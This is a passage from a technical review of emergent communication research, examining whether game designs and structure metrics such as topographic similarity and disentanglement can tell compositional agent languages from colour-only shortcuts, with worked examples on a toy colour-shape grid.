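| 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on | 91.7% | 0.25 |

The same thing can happen with coloured shapes. On the grid of three colours and three shapes, agents with a colour-only language can win up to 83.3% of rounds with two random candidates. They could do just as well using only the first symbol of Kharitonov and Baroni's opaque code. That symbol is the same for the red sphere, the green box and the blue cylinder, which share neither colour nor shape.

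The reconstruction game distinguishes these two languages only if a nearly correct answer gets partial credit. If the receiver must get both colour and shape right, it succeeds a third of the time with either language. If each attribute counts separately, the receiver averages 1⅓ correct attributes out of two with the colour-only language and ⅔ with the opaque symbol. Ben Zion and colleagues point out that many published games called reconstruction games score only exact matches or probabilities. They treat these games as a form of discrimination, because such scores don't measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one.

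Even with partial credit, semantic consistency is a much weaker property than composition. A colour-only language is semantically consistent, because two red objects are more alike than two random ones. With only three messages available, naming the colour would be one of the best codes for reconstructing the nine objects. The theorem supports using reconstruction to prevent arbitrary groupings, but not to prevent shortcuts through a single attribute.

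Which images count as similar also depends on how the experimenters measure distance between them. If they compare images pixel by pixel, two different shapes in the same place may count as more similar than the same shape in two different places.

### What the agents learned in practice

The theorem describes which codes are optimal, but training does not necessarily produce the strangest of them. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore trained agents on images of single objects, each with one of eight shapes and one of seven colours. The objects also varied in position, rotation and size. Messages had four symbols from an alphabet of ten. One group of agents learned by reconstruction and another by discrimination among 41 candidates. Both groups then took the same discrimination test, in which the reconstruction agents chose the candidate closest to their reconstruction.

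| | Reconstruction | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 41 candidates | 31.6% | 62.0% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Average variance within a message | 1,334 | 2,280 |
| Same, with images reassigned at random | 2,555 | 2,794 |
| Different messages used for 896 images | 307 | 252 |

The last comparison of variances shows how much the agents grouped similar images together. For each code, the researchers shuffled which images got which message but kept the number of images per message the same. The reconstruction agents' groups had 48% less variance than the shuffled groups, and the discrimination agents' groups had 18% less. Both kinds of agents therefore grouped similar images together, but the discrimination agents did so much less.

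The agents' 62.0% accuracy doesn't show that they had any words for colour or shape. By the formula for the single-attribute ceiling, with 41 candidates, naming the colour would win 17.0% of rounds, naming the shape 19.4%, and naming both 71.3%. The agents' accuracy was much closer to the last figure, which might suggest that they combined colour and shape, but their topographic similarity was only 0.09. This low value doesn't rule out some words for colour or shape, because the measure also reflects position, size and rotation.

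In theory, a discrimination sender should benefit from using as many messages as possible, as evenly as possible, but these agents used fewer than the reconstruction agents. The difference was much larger on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the discrimination agents used 402 messages and the reconstruction agents used 2,524. Ben Zion and colleagues leave this mismatch with the theory to future work, but they note that the theory often assumes a receiver that can learn any rule, whereas real networks have limited capacity and are hard to train with discrete messages.

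The MNIST results also show that the other differences between the two groups depend on the images. Topographic similarity was almost the same for both, at 0.365 with reconstruction and 0.360 with discrimination. The reconstruction agents picked the target more often (88.0% against 78.8%), although only the discrimination agents had trained on that task.

A third group on MNIST played a discrimination game in which the distractor was never the same digit as the target. Relative to random assignment, their messages matched the digits more closely than either other group's did. This agrees with another result from Ben Zion and colleagues, that such a game rewards senders for using each message for only one label. But the researchers had to use the digit labels to choose the distractors, so the concept was already built into the game.

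### Signs of recognisable content

Some agents do seem to communicate about things that people would recognise. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) had agents with different pretrained image networks play together. Their code partly transferred to new data, including kinds of thing they had not seen in training, and analysis suggested that the messages encoded high-level features. This may be because different networks share fewer peculiarities for the agents to exploit.

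*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applied machine translation to messages about images. The translations captured the main objects or themes but missed some details. Identifying a theme requires more than sorting images arbitrarily, but it doesn't require composition.

Whether agents communicate about recognisable content may depend on whether the sender and receiver see the same picture. *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication* (2024) trained agents to communicate about how objects were arranged. Agents that always saw identical target images in training did well on tests of the same kind, but failed when their images showed the same arrangement with different pixels.

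Showing the agents different pictures removes many low-level cues, but the agents may then rely on a simple attribute. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game C, the target's position differed between the two pictures, and the agents mainly named its colour.

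## Tests on unseen combinations of colour and shape

Researchers usually test for compositional generalisation by leaving some combinations, such as the red sphere, out of training and then using them as targets. A low score suggests that the agents cannot recombine what they know about colour and shape, but a high score is harder to interpret because agents that name only the colour already have a word that fits the new object.

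### Why a colour-only language passes

Suppose there are eight colours and five shapes, and the researchers hold out five of the 40 kinds of object: the blue box, the red sphere, the white cylinder, the grey capsule and the yellow ellipsoid. Each training round has a target and one random distractor from the other 35 kinds. Five colours now have four kinds of object each and three colours have five, so the two objects share a colour with probability

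(5 × 4² + 3 × 5²) / 35² = 12.7%

Agents that name only the colour lose half of the rounds in which the target and distractor share a colour, which limits their accuracy in training to 93.7%. When the target is a new red sphere and the distractor can be any of the 40 kinds, the two share a colour in 12.5% of rounds and the limit is 93.8%. These agents can therefore do as well on the new combination as in training.

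The table compares them with agents that name both attributes and agents that have a separate word for each object. It assumes that the latter have to guess when the target is new, although a receiver that reasons by elimination could sometimes succeed.

| Target and distractor | Colour only | Colour and shape | One word per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 93.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| New target, distractor from all 40 kinds | 93.8% | 98.8% | 50% |
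| New target, familiar distractor | 94.3% | 100% | 50% |
| New target, different new distractor | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The test is good at detecting agents that have memorised a word for each object, but much worse at distinguishing agents that name only the colour from agents that name both attributes. In the last row, it cannot distinguish them at all. The five held-out objects all have different colours, so if researchers also draw the distractors from this set, colour always identifies the target. Holding out one object per colour and one per shape therefore makes the test easier for a colour-only language, even though the design looks balanced.

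A small gap between training and test accuracy is not evidence of composition, since a language that describes only colour would also produce one. The agents must still recognise red on a shape they have never seen in red, but this is a visual task that doesn't require recombining words. It is also unclear whether the success of Mu and Goodman's agents on unseen concepts shows composition.

### Five new objects

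Choi and colleagues held out exactly these five objects in one training run of their same-or-different game. After training, the agents judged 97.8% of training pairs correctly, far more than they could have by using colour alone on that mix of pairs.

The test used a different mix of pairs. Choi and colleagues gave each new object to the sender and paired it with all 40 kinds on the receiver's side, ten times each. They then swapped the two sides and repeated the procedure. Finally, they gave the new object to both agents ten times.

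| New object | Given to sender | Given to receiver | Given to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Red sphere | 92% | 91% | 80% |
| White cylinder | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Grey capsule | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Yellow ellipsoid | 91% | 90% | 100% |

A receiver that answers "same" whenever the colours match scores 90% in the first two columns, as it does with random pairs. The scores for the blue box and the white cylinder are clearly higher. The other three are within two points of 90%, and with 400 trials per score, a difference that small could easily be chance.

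No score in these columns is higher than the 97.5% that a receiver would get by always answering "different". Choi and colleagues ruled out that strategy with the last column, where it would have scored 0%. But that column doesn't rule out a receiver that goes by colour, which would score 100%. With only ten trials, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right about once in nine attempts, so the differences between 80%, 90% and 100% mean little.

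A mixture of the two strategies fits the results for the red sphere almost perfectly. A receiver that knows only that the sender's object is red, and answers "same" to red objects 80% of the time, would average 3.2 errors on the four other red objects and 0.2 on the red sphere. That is 3.4 errors across the 40 kinds of object, or 91.5% accuracy. The agents scored 92% and 91%, with 80% in the last column. From the accuracies alone, one might conclude that they were naming the colour of the red sphere and ignoring its shape.

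The messages rule this out. Choi and colleagues list the ones that the agents used most often:

| New object | Usual messages | Overlap with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Blue box | eight or nine *e*'s | Cyan cylinder (eight *e*'s) |
| Red sphere | e, ea | Grey sphere (both messages) |
| White cylinder | bbbb, bbbd | Magenta box (both messages) |
| Grey capsule | e, a | Yellow ellipsoid (both messages) |
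| Yellow ellipsoid | a, e | Grey capsule (both messages) |

The agents used the same messages for the red sphere and the grey sphere, but different ones, *eee* or *eea*, for the red box. In a colour-only language, the red sphere and the red box would share messages. So if anything, the agents had trouble conveying the red sphere's colour. They scored close to the colour-only figure because their code used the same short messages for several objects.

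Familiar objects had the same problem. The red box, for example, shared both its messages with the grey cylinder. New combinations were only slightly harder for these agents than familiar ones. In a separate test of every object in the sender's position, the five new objects averaged 93.1% and the 35 familiar ones 95.2%.

Some evidence also supports recombination. For five of the eight colours, the code worked roughly like addition and subtraction. A box counted for six *e*'s, a cylinder for five, a sphere for four, a capsule for three and an ellipsoid for two, and the colour added or removed some. Red removed four and put a final *e* or *a* in their place, so the red box became *eee* or *eea*. For the unseen red sphere, this rule predicts *e* or *a*, and the agents sent *e* or *ea*. Choi and colleagues found a clear pattern in the messages for every new object except the yellow ellipsoid.

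However, they worked out the rules after seeing the messages and allowed for deleted symbols and irregular endings. A rule that predicts a single *e* is easy to satisfy by chance in a language with five symbols. The evidence is better for the blue box and the white cylinder, whose messages are longer and follow the pattern without deletions. These are also the two objects for which accuracy was clearly above the colour-only score.

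Separate results for the same-colour pairs would have resolved most of this uncertainty. Only 40 of the 400 trials for each object and role paired it with a different object of the same colour, and a colour-only language would fail on those trials. For the blue box, the agents made about 12 errors in 400 trials. Even if all of these were in the 40 same-colour trials, the agents got about 28 of those right, so they must have conveyed something about shape. For the red sphere, they made about 32 errors, so they could have got anywhere from 8 to 40 of the same-colour trials right.

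Choi and colleagues describe another way to pass such a test. An agent that knows only the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle could describe a new blue circle as "blue, not square, not triangle", and a partner with the same experience would understand. Choi and colleagues leave open whether this description is as compositional as "blue circle".

### Does generalisation require compositional messages?

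Even if researchers exclude the colour-only language, agents may not need compositional messages to pass the test. Most work on this question uses lists of symbols instead of images and asks the receiver to reconstruct the object. If each of two attributes has 100 values, a sender that names only one leaves the receiver with a 1% chance of guessing the other, so this shortcut almost always fails.

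Kottur, Moura and colleagues, in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), trained agents to hold multi-turn dialogues about objects with a few attributes. They found that compositional languages emerged only when they restricted how the agents could communicate. They judged languages largely by whether the agents could handle unseen combinations of attributes, so they did not separate composition from generalisation.

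Chaabouni and colleagues gave their agents objects with two to four attributes and between 4 and 100 values for each, and held out a random 10% of the combinations. Agents generalised poorly when there were few possible objects and almost perfectly when there were many, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the number of possible objects and test accuracy. The pattern held when the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed, so the larger amount of data does not explain it. They think generalisation depends on how many different values each value is combined with in training, and they warn against drawing conclusions from failures in experiments with few possible objects, such as Kottur and colleagues'.

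They then compared test accuracy with three measures of structure in the messages. They found a significant correlation with any of the three in only 4 of 141 settings, about what chance would produce. In the setting they studied most closely, with two attributes of 100 values each, languages with more than 98% accuracy on unseen combinations ranged from highly irregular to fairly regular. For example, the topographic similarity of these languages ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

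This is good evidence that agents can generalise with irregular messages, but weaker evidence that structure makes no difference. Each setting had about ten runs, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.8 to be significant at the chosen level. Where nearly every run succeeded, there was also little variation in accuracy for structure to explain. Languages in which each position in the message mostly conveyed one attribute did usually generalise, with 90% of them scoring above 80% on unseen combinations.

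Structure mattered much more to new receivers. Chaabouni and colleagues took senders from successful pairs, stopped them from learning, and trained new receivers on their messages. The more regular the language, the faster the new receivers learned it and the better they handled unseen combinations. For receivers like the original ones, regularity had a correlation of about 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with performance on unseen combinations. Agents that learn together can adapt to each other's irregularities, so their success depends less on the language being regular.

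Kharitonov and Baroni argued that even this depends on the task, because their receivers could generalise from an opaque code when the task suited it. In another task, the receiver had to output other arithmetical mixtures of the two attributes. With both the opaque and the compositional code, the receiver learned the training combinations perfectly but got none of the unseen ones right. In a separate experiment, the messages gave the position of a point on a disc, using either its ordinary coordinates or coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. Each symbol in the rotated code mixed the two original coordinates, but the receivers learned both codes about equally well.

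### A harder choice of combinations

In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Michal Auersperger and Pavel Pecina accept much of this but object to testing on a random tenth of the combinations, because each value still appears with about 90 different partners in training. Humans can use a new word after one or two examples, and they expect composition to help when examples are that scarce.

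One experiment used Chaabouni and colleagues' game, with two attributes whose values run from 0 to 99. The agents trained on 90% of the pairs without a 0, but on only three pairs with one: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). One test used the remaining pairs without a 0, and the other used the 196 unseen pairs that contained one, such as (0, 57).

They compared the recurrent networks from the earlier study with networks that use a form of attention, which lets a network focus on particular parts of a sequence. Before letting the agents invent a language, they trained each receiver on regular messages they had written themselves. The table shows average accuracy over 20 runs.

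| Agents | Unseen pairs without a 0 | Unseen pairs with a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard receiver, prepared messages | 100% | 44% |
| Attention receiver, prepared messages | 100% | 100% |
| Standard pair, own language | 91% | 0% |
| Attention pair, own language | 98% | 42% |

The agents perform similarly on the ordinary test but very differently on the harder one. The standard receivers had trouble with the rare value even when the messages were perfectly regular, so a regular language is not enough by itself to ensure generalisation. The receivers may have struggled partly because their networks were larger than necessary, since a standard receiver with a fifth as many hidden units scored 81%.

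The 42% average combines three groups of attention pairs, which scored close to 0%, just under 50% and almost 100%. When agents made errors, they usually got the other value right and replaced the 0 with the same wrong value each time. The 0 comes first in half of the 196 test pairs and second in the other half, so agents that learned to convey it in only one position scored about 50%.

Auersperger and Pecina measured structure by topographic similarity and by how consistently each position in a message conveyed one attribute. On either measure, no run with a low score succeeded on unseen combinations, and several runs with high scores failed. They concluded that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, which is almost the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues found.

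This evidence does not strongly support the claim that a regular language is necessary for passing. Only the attention pairs succeeded, and Auersperger and Pecina had chosen that architecture because it favours compositional solutions. Those pairs' languages were nearly all quite regular, with an average topographic similarity of 0.83. The experiment therefore produced few irregular languages with a realistic chance of passing, so it provides little evidence about whether one could. It does show that a receiver can score perfectly on the usual random split and still fail badly when a value is rare.

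The two groups' results are compatible. When agents have seen a colour or shape in many combinations, they can learn an irregular way of expressing it that still works for the few combinations they haven't seen. When they have seen it in only two or three, they have little basis for describing new combinations unless it has its own word.

A colour-only language can still pass a test with a harder split, however. Even if the agents see red only on boxes in training, their word for red still fits a new red sphere. Restricting the training combinations makes memorisation and irregular codes less useful, but a test of composition also needs distractors or a receiver's task that make colour insufficient.

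### Symbols and images

How researchers split the combinations between training and testing can affect results with images even when it makes no difference with symbols. In *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) compared two splits on pictures of a heart that varied in horizontal position, vertical position and orientation, with eight values for each. They marked half of each attribute's values as special and put every picture with two or more special values in the test set. This gave 256 combinations for training and 256 for testing. The agents saw each special value in training, but only alongside ordinary values of the other attributes.

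In the "interpolation" split, special and ordinary values alternated. In the "extrapolation" split, the first four values of each attribute were special, which put the test combinations together in one region. The gap between training and test accuracy depended strongly on the split with images, but not with symbols.

The result for symbols is expected, because the agents received each value as a separate symbol with no order, so "the first four" and "every other one" differ only in how the researchers number the values. In an image, however, a heart in the third position looks much like a heart in the second or fourth, so the network can treat an unseen combination as a slight variation on a familiar one. The same may be true of colours. Cyan is closer to blue than to red, so a test on an unseen cyan sphere may be easier if the agents have trained on blue spheres.

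Denamganaï and Walker tested with 63 distractors. A sender that named only one attribute with eight values would win about 12.5% of these rounds, so single-attribute languages are easy to detect. Across their settings, topographic similarity did not correlate significantly with accuracy on unseen combinations (correlation 0.136). Irregular languages thus did about as well as regular ones here too, in a game with images and a receiver that chooses among candidates.

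| Work | Input | Receiver's task | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Images | Judge whether two objects are the same kind | 5 of 40 kinds |
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Symbols | Reconstruct the object | Random 10% |
| Kharitonov and Baroni | Symbols | Output the attributes or a function of them | Random 20% |
| Auersperger and Pecina | Symbols | Reconstruct the object | Random 10%, plus nearly all pairs with one rare value |
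| Denamganaï and Walker | Symbols and images | Pick the target from 64 candidates | Combinations of two or more special values |

The experiments that dominate the dispute therefore differ considerably from a referential game with coloured shapes. Agents that receive symbols do not have to discover that colour and shape are separate, and agents that must reconstruct the object cannot ignore either attribute. These experiments are relevant to whether a language that conveys both attributes has to be regular. Choi and colleagues' test is more relevant to whether agents convey both attributes at all, but its scores alone are ambiguous for three out of five objects.

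### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments often start from networks already trained on images or language. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) gave agents image features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. In one game, the sender saw a photograph from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and the receiver picked the matching category from five. The agents trained on 80 categories. On the other 20, they were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Comparing the DINOv2 features without messages gave 50.2%, so the features contained useful information that the agents failed to communicate.

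These agents had apparently learned a code for each category, and a held-out test is good at detecting that kind of language. If they had named a broad property, such as the main colour, those names would probably have carried over to the new categories and raised their score. However, this is not quite a test of new combinations, because an unseen category may not consist of familiar parts.

On the same images, agents that had to communicate continuous properties did better. They scored 40.5% with six properties (chance was 1.6%) and 75.9% with two (chance was 50%). The paper describes both codes as compositional, but if the score counts the two properties equally, an agent in the second case would get 75% by conveying one property perfectly and leaving the receiver to guess the other.

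Carmeli and colleagues train agents in two stages. The agents first develop a set of words in games with several targets, then combine those words in new ways to describe images in an ordinary referential game. They achieve perfect results on some datasets. Since the agents acquire their words through the games, their combinations do not come from human text.

A language model trained on millions of descriptions such as "a small red circle" has already learned that colour, shape and size are separate and that words for them combine. If it invents a code with one symbol for each, it may simply be translating such descriptions. Success on unseen combinations would then show that the model can apply a familiar structure to unfamiliar symbols, not that it developed the structure through the game. Talebirad and colleagues, whose language models wrote down policies in English, drew every round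 from the same eight objects, so their game does not test new combinations.

Anand and colleagues tested unseen combinations. To make it harder for the models to rely on prior knowledge, they used strings of arbitrary letters as objects, wrote the messages in a separate alphabet, and chose models from different companies, with GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. In the first game, each object had four letters with eight possible values each, which gives 4,096 objects, and the models played with only a fraction of them. On the objects left out of play, successful pairs scored above 58.9%, the baseline for a receiver given only the pattern of repeated letters.

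That baseline does not rule out a language that names only one attribute. By the formula for the single-attribute ceiling, naming just one of the four letters would win 65.6% of rounds with eight random candidates. Besides accuracy, Anand and colleagues report that successful runs gave each letter its own block of symbols, and they could read the code directly in the models' optimised instructions.

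Their second game is more unusual. The objects had three letters with six values each, and the messages had eight symbols from an alphabet of two. A separate block for each letter would need nine symbols, so the most obvious compositional code does not fit. In the successful runs, the models treated the object as a number in base six and wrote that number in binary. For example, if the letters *k*, *b* and *q* stand for 3, 5 and 4, then *kbq* is

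3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

or 10001110 in binary. Replacing *k* with *q* gives 178, or 10110010, which changes four symbols in the middle of the message. No fixed part of the message stands for the first letter, yet a receiver that knows the rule can decode an object it has never met. This is generalisation from a systematic code that would fail Kharitonov and Baroni's strict definition of compositionality.

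The models are unlikely to have invented the idea, because number bases are common in the text that language models train on. A third model, Claude Opus 4.8, also rewrote the players' instructions after reading records of their games, and it could have contributed the rule. Even so, the models had difficulty agreeing on a suitable structure. The first version of the system did little better than chance. Some runs succeeded, but only after the researchers penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory and trained the sender first.

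*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) presents a benchmark that excludes models trained on human language or mathematics. The sender sees a picture of objects, alone or in rows and columns, and sends a message of up to eight characters. The receiver then chooses among four pictures. After initial training, the agents are tested on kinds of object and quantities they have never seen, first with feedback and then without.

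Ten pairs of people scored 87% in the final phase, and the best neural network scored 72%. On questions with both a new object and a new quantity, people scored 69%, that network scored 38%, and a variant of it that was worse overall scored 62%. The last three scores are all rounded multiples of one thirteenth, so they probably come from just 13 questions.

These questions are more demanding than a test on an unseen combination such as a red sphere, because the parts themselves are new. But Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that agents might still succeed through shortcuts. An agent that can tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones may narrow down the candidates without understanding the message, and one that matches images pixel by pixel may do well without understanding number. Cooper and Cooper tried to write questions that require the message, but say they cannot guarantee that agents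 would have to adapt their language to get a perfect score.

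## Scores for structure in the messages

Besides accuracy, researchers usually report a score for how orderly the messages are. If a colour-only language always scored badly, researchers could use these scores to detect it, and the fourth premise would be false. We can check this on the toy grid of three colours and three shapes, where we know what every message means. The colour-only language gets a perfect score on three of the five measures below.

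### Topographic similarity

The most common measure goes back to an observation about ordinary language. Brighton and Kirby, in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (2006), note that "nearby meanings tend to map to nearby signals". "Large olive pike" and "large olive tench" have similar meanings and share most of their words. Brighton and Kirby admit that this is a crude description of language, and they mostly show the pattern in pictures. Later researchers turned it into a number, which they calculate in four steps:

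1. List every pair of objects.
2. For each pair, count the attributes on which the two objects differ.
3. Find the edit distance between their messages, which is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

The nine objects on the toy grid form 36 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, colour-only | Edit distance, colour plus shape |
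|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same shape, different colour | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different colour and shape | 18 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the language with colour plus shape, the edit distance always equals the number of attributes that differ, so the score is 1. In the colour-only language, the two agree except on the nine pairs with the same shape and the nine with the same colour, which should be equally far apart but are not. When both distances take only two values, the rank correlation reduces to a simple formula for a two-by-two table:

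(9 × 18 − 9 × 0) / √(18 × 18 × 9 × 27) = 0.58

On a grid of five colours and five shapes, there are 50 pairs with the same colour, 50 with the same shape and 200 with neither in common. The colour-only score rises to

(50 × 200 − 50 × 0) / √(100 × 200 × 50 × 250) = 0.63

Topographic similarity is the Pearson correlation between the number of attributes on which two objects differ and the number of symbols on which their messages differ. With n colours and n shapes, a language that has one word for each colour and none for shape scores √((n − 1)/2n), which approaches 0.71 as the grid grows. Such a language can therefore score 0.6, so that score doesn't mean a language is 60% of the way to composition.

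On the common grid of eight colours and five shapes, a language that names only the colour scores 0.54 and one that names only the shape scores 0.75, even though naming the colour wins more rounds when there are two candidates. The shape-only language scores higher because 140 pairs of objects share a shape and only 80 share a colour, so it gives identical messages to more of the pairs that differ in just one attribute.

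The measure correctly gives memorised words a score of exactly 0. With one word per object, half of the pairs that differ in one attribute share a symbol, and so do half of the pairs that differ in both.

Researchers often compare their agents with a random language, but this is an easy standard to beat. *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* (Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues, 2021) calculates the expected score of a language that assigns two-symbol messages to objects at random. With five symbols, it is at most 0.2. It is above zero because the calculation includes pairs of an object with itself, for which both distances are zero. Including these pairs also raises the score of the colour-only language on the five-by-five grid from 0.63 to 0.69. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave lists of attributes to untrained agents with random weights, similar objects still got somewhat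 similar messages, although the agents communicated no better than chance.

Comparing a score with that of the best single-attribute language is more informative, but a lower score doesn't show that the agents name only one attribute. In Chaabouni and colleagues' reconstruction game with 100 values per attribute, a language that named one attribute would score about 0.70. The languages that generalised almost perfectly all scored 0.64 or less, even though they must have conveyed both attributes for the receivers to reconstruct them.

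### The colour language that scored 0.06

The agents in game D of Lazaridou and colleagues sorted objects perfectly by colour, on a grid of five colours and five shapes. By the calculation above, their topographic similarity should have been 0.63, but it was only 0.06.

Part of the reason is that Lazaridou and colleagues described each scene by its floor colour and the object's location, colour and shape. Two red spheres in different places on different floors therefore counted as quite different, although the agents sent the same message for both.

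If there were three floor colours and nine locations, all equally likely, and each attribute counted equally, a perfect colour-only language would score about 0.48. If horizontal and vertical position counted as separate attributes with three values each, the score would fall to about 0.39. These figures assume that any two different messages are equally far apart. If the edit distances between the five messages varied without regard to meaning, the score could drop further, to about 0.27.

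The extra attributes therefore lower the score considerably but don't bring it down to 0.06. The remaining difference may come from how Lazaridou and colleagues measured the distance between scenes. For example, if they used exact coordinates, location could have outweighed everything else. The score was close to zero even though a person could describe the code in one sentence. Scores from experiments that describe their objects differently are not comparable.

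### Which attributes count

Every score depends on the attributes the researchers choose. Kuciński and colleagues illustrate this with four objects. In their first language, *aa* means a red square, *ba* a red circle, *ab* a green square and *bb* a green circle. This language is compositional, since the first symbol gives the shape and the second the colour. They then swap the messages for the two circles. The first symbol still gives the shape, but the second is now *a* for red squares and green circles and *b* for green squares and red circles.

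The new language has a topographic similarity of −0.5 when measured against colour and shape. If we replace colour with the odd attribute that groups red squares with green circles, the same messages score 1. Kuciński and colleagues prove that when all combinations are equally common, a learner has no reason to prefer colour to the odd attribute based on the data alone. Any preference must come from the agents' design or the training task.

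Kharitonov and Baroni's opaque code, whose symbols give the difference and the sum of the two attributes, is a more extreme case. On the toy grid, two objects that share a colour or a shape differ in both symbols, while two that share neither have one symbol in common. The code is perfectly systematic, but its topographic similarity is −1, the lowest possible score. With 31 values per attribute, as in the original experiment, the score would be about −0.07, close to that of a code with no structure.

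Unlike accuracy, topographic similarity can distinguish a recognisable attribute from an arbitrary grouping. On the toy grid, agents that send only the first symbol of the opaque code win as many rounds as agents that name the colour, but they score −0.58 on topographic similarity, while the agents that name the colour score 0.58. The measure still can't establish that agents convey more than one attribute.

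### Disentanglement

Chaabouni and colleagues wanted measures that look for particular kinds of composition. Their positional disentanglement checks whether each position in the message is about one attribute only. For each position j, they calculate the mutual information between the symbol s_j and every attribute. They subtract the second-highest value from the highest and divide by the entropy of the symbol, H(s_j), which measures how much the symbol varies:

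[I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j)

Here a₁ is the attribute that the position gives the most information about, and a₂ is the attribute that ranks second. The score is the average over all positions and ranges from 0 to 1.

In the colour-only language, the single symbol conveys 1.58 bits about colour and nothing about shape, and its entropy is also 1.58 bits. The score is therefore 1, because the formula penalises positions that mix attributes but not the absence of an attribute from every position. Adding a second symbol that never changes would not lower the score, because Chaabouni and colleagues ignore positions with zero entropy.

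The language with synonyms scores lower, even though it has words for both attributes. Its first symbol still conveys 1.58 bits about colour, but there are now six equally likely colour words, with an entropy of 2.58 bits, so the score is 1.58/2.58, or 0.61.

Korbak and colleagues point out that positional disentanglement assumes a fixed word order. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement drops this assumption. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes it as a measure for languages in which only how often each symbol occurs carries meaning. The formula is the same, except that it uses the count of each symbol in the message instead of the symbol at each position, and averages over the alphabet.

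If the sender put the two symbols of the colour-plus-shape language in random order, a red sphere could be *ax* or *xa*. Positional disentanglement would then be 0, because each position would convey colour and shape equally, but bag-of-symbols disentanglement would be 1. The colour-only language again scores 1 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, if we average over the symbols it uses. The language with synonyms scores 0.49, because the absence of *a* no longer rules out red.

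Chaabouni and colleagues built three small languages to show how the measures can disagree. One used two symbols for the first attribute and one for the second. It scored 1 on positional disentanglement, but 0.82 on topographic similarity and 0.42 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement. Among languages that agents developed themselves, correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.38, so a language may score high on one measure and low on another.

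The measures also differ in how well they predict success on unseen combinations. Languages with high positional disentanglement usually did well. But only 50% of the languages that scored above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement exceeded 80% accuracy on these combinations, and only 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity did. Scores on both of these measures also tended to fall when agents had more possible messages, which makes it harder to compare agents with different alphabets or message lengths.

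### Adjusted mutual information

Mu and Goodman used a measure that ignores the symbols inside a message and treats every different message as a separate label. It asks how closely the messages M match the concepts C, after allowing for the match one would expect by chance, E[I]:

AMI = (I(M; C) − E[I]) / (max(H(M), H(C)) − E[I])

With many rounds and few messages, E[I] is close to zero. On the toy grid, colour-only messages then convey 1.58 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify an object, so they score 0.50. The language with synonyms conveys all 3.17 bits, but its 36 messages have an entropy of 5.17 bits, so it scores 0.61.

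This is the only one of the five measures that ranks the language with synonyms above the colour-only language, but it can't detect composition. A language with one word per object and the language with colour plus shape both score 1, because each has exactly one message for each object.

The correction for chance matters when there are many different messages. If each of the 900 toy images appears once and has its own message, the message identifies the object in every image. Any random assignment of unique messages would do equally well, so the adjusted score is 0.

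Mu and Goodman's results show why such a check is useful. In their ordinary referential game with six colours and five shapes, agents were right 97% of the time on familiar combinations and 98% on unseen ones, yet their messages had very little to do with the combinations of colour and shape. The adjusted mutual information was only 0.04, whereas a consistent colour-only language would have scored about 0.53. The messages for any one combination were about as varied as 160 equally likely messages would be.

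When agents had to communicate about sets of objects, their accuracy was lower but the score rose to between 0.59 and 0.66. For comparison, a single-attribute language that perfectly conveyed the colour part of each of the 312 concepts but left out the shape would score about 0.51.

### Tree reconstruction error

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) takes the more direct approach of trying to rebuild the language from parts. The researcher first decides how parts combine and how to measure the distance between two messages. A program then searches for one part per value, such as red or sphere, so that the combined parts come as close as possible to the real messages. The average remaining distance is called the tree reconstruction error, and it is zero when the parts reproduce every message exactly.

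On the toy grid, each part is one symbol or nothing, the colour part comes first, and the error is the average number of wrong symbols per message. The language with colour plus shape has an error of 0. So does the colour-only language, because the program can set red to *a* and leave the part for sphere empty. With one word per object, the best parts get 7 symbols wrong across the nine messages, for an error of 0.78. With synonyms, the program must use one of two equally common words for each value, so it gets one of the two symbols wrong on average. This error of 1.00 is higher than that of the one-word-per-object language, which has no parts.

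Andreas found that the problem with empty parts arises in practice. He trained 100 pairs of agents to describe two objects, each with two attributes, and held out a third of the possible pairs of objects. Languages with a lower error had a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = 0.50), but the agents using them earned less reward overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward). Many low-error languages were trivial. For example, if a sender transmits the same message every time, its messages are easy to rebuild from parts.

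The rule for combining parts also has to be fairly restricted. Andreas proves that if the program may choose any rule, and no two inputs have the same description, some rule always reduces the error to zero, such as one that lists the right message for every combination.

The table collects the results for the toy grid, assuming that the sender makes a new choice among synonyms each time. Higher scores indicate more structure for every measure except tree reconstruction error.

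| Measure | Colour-only | One word per object | Colour plus shape | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
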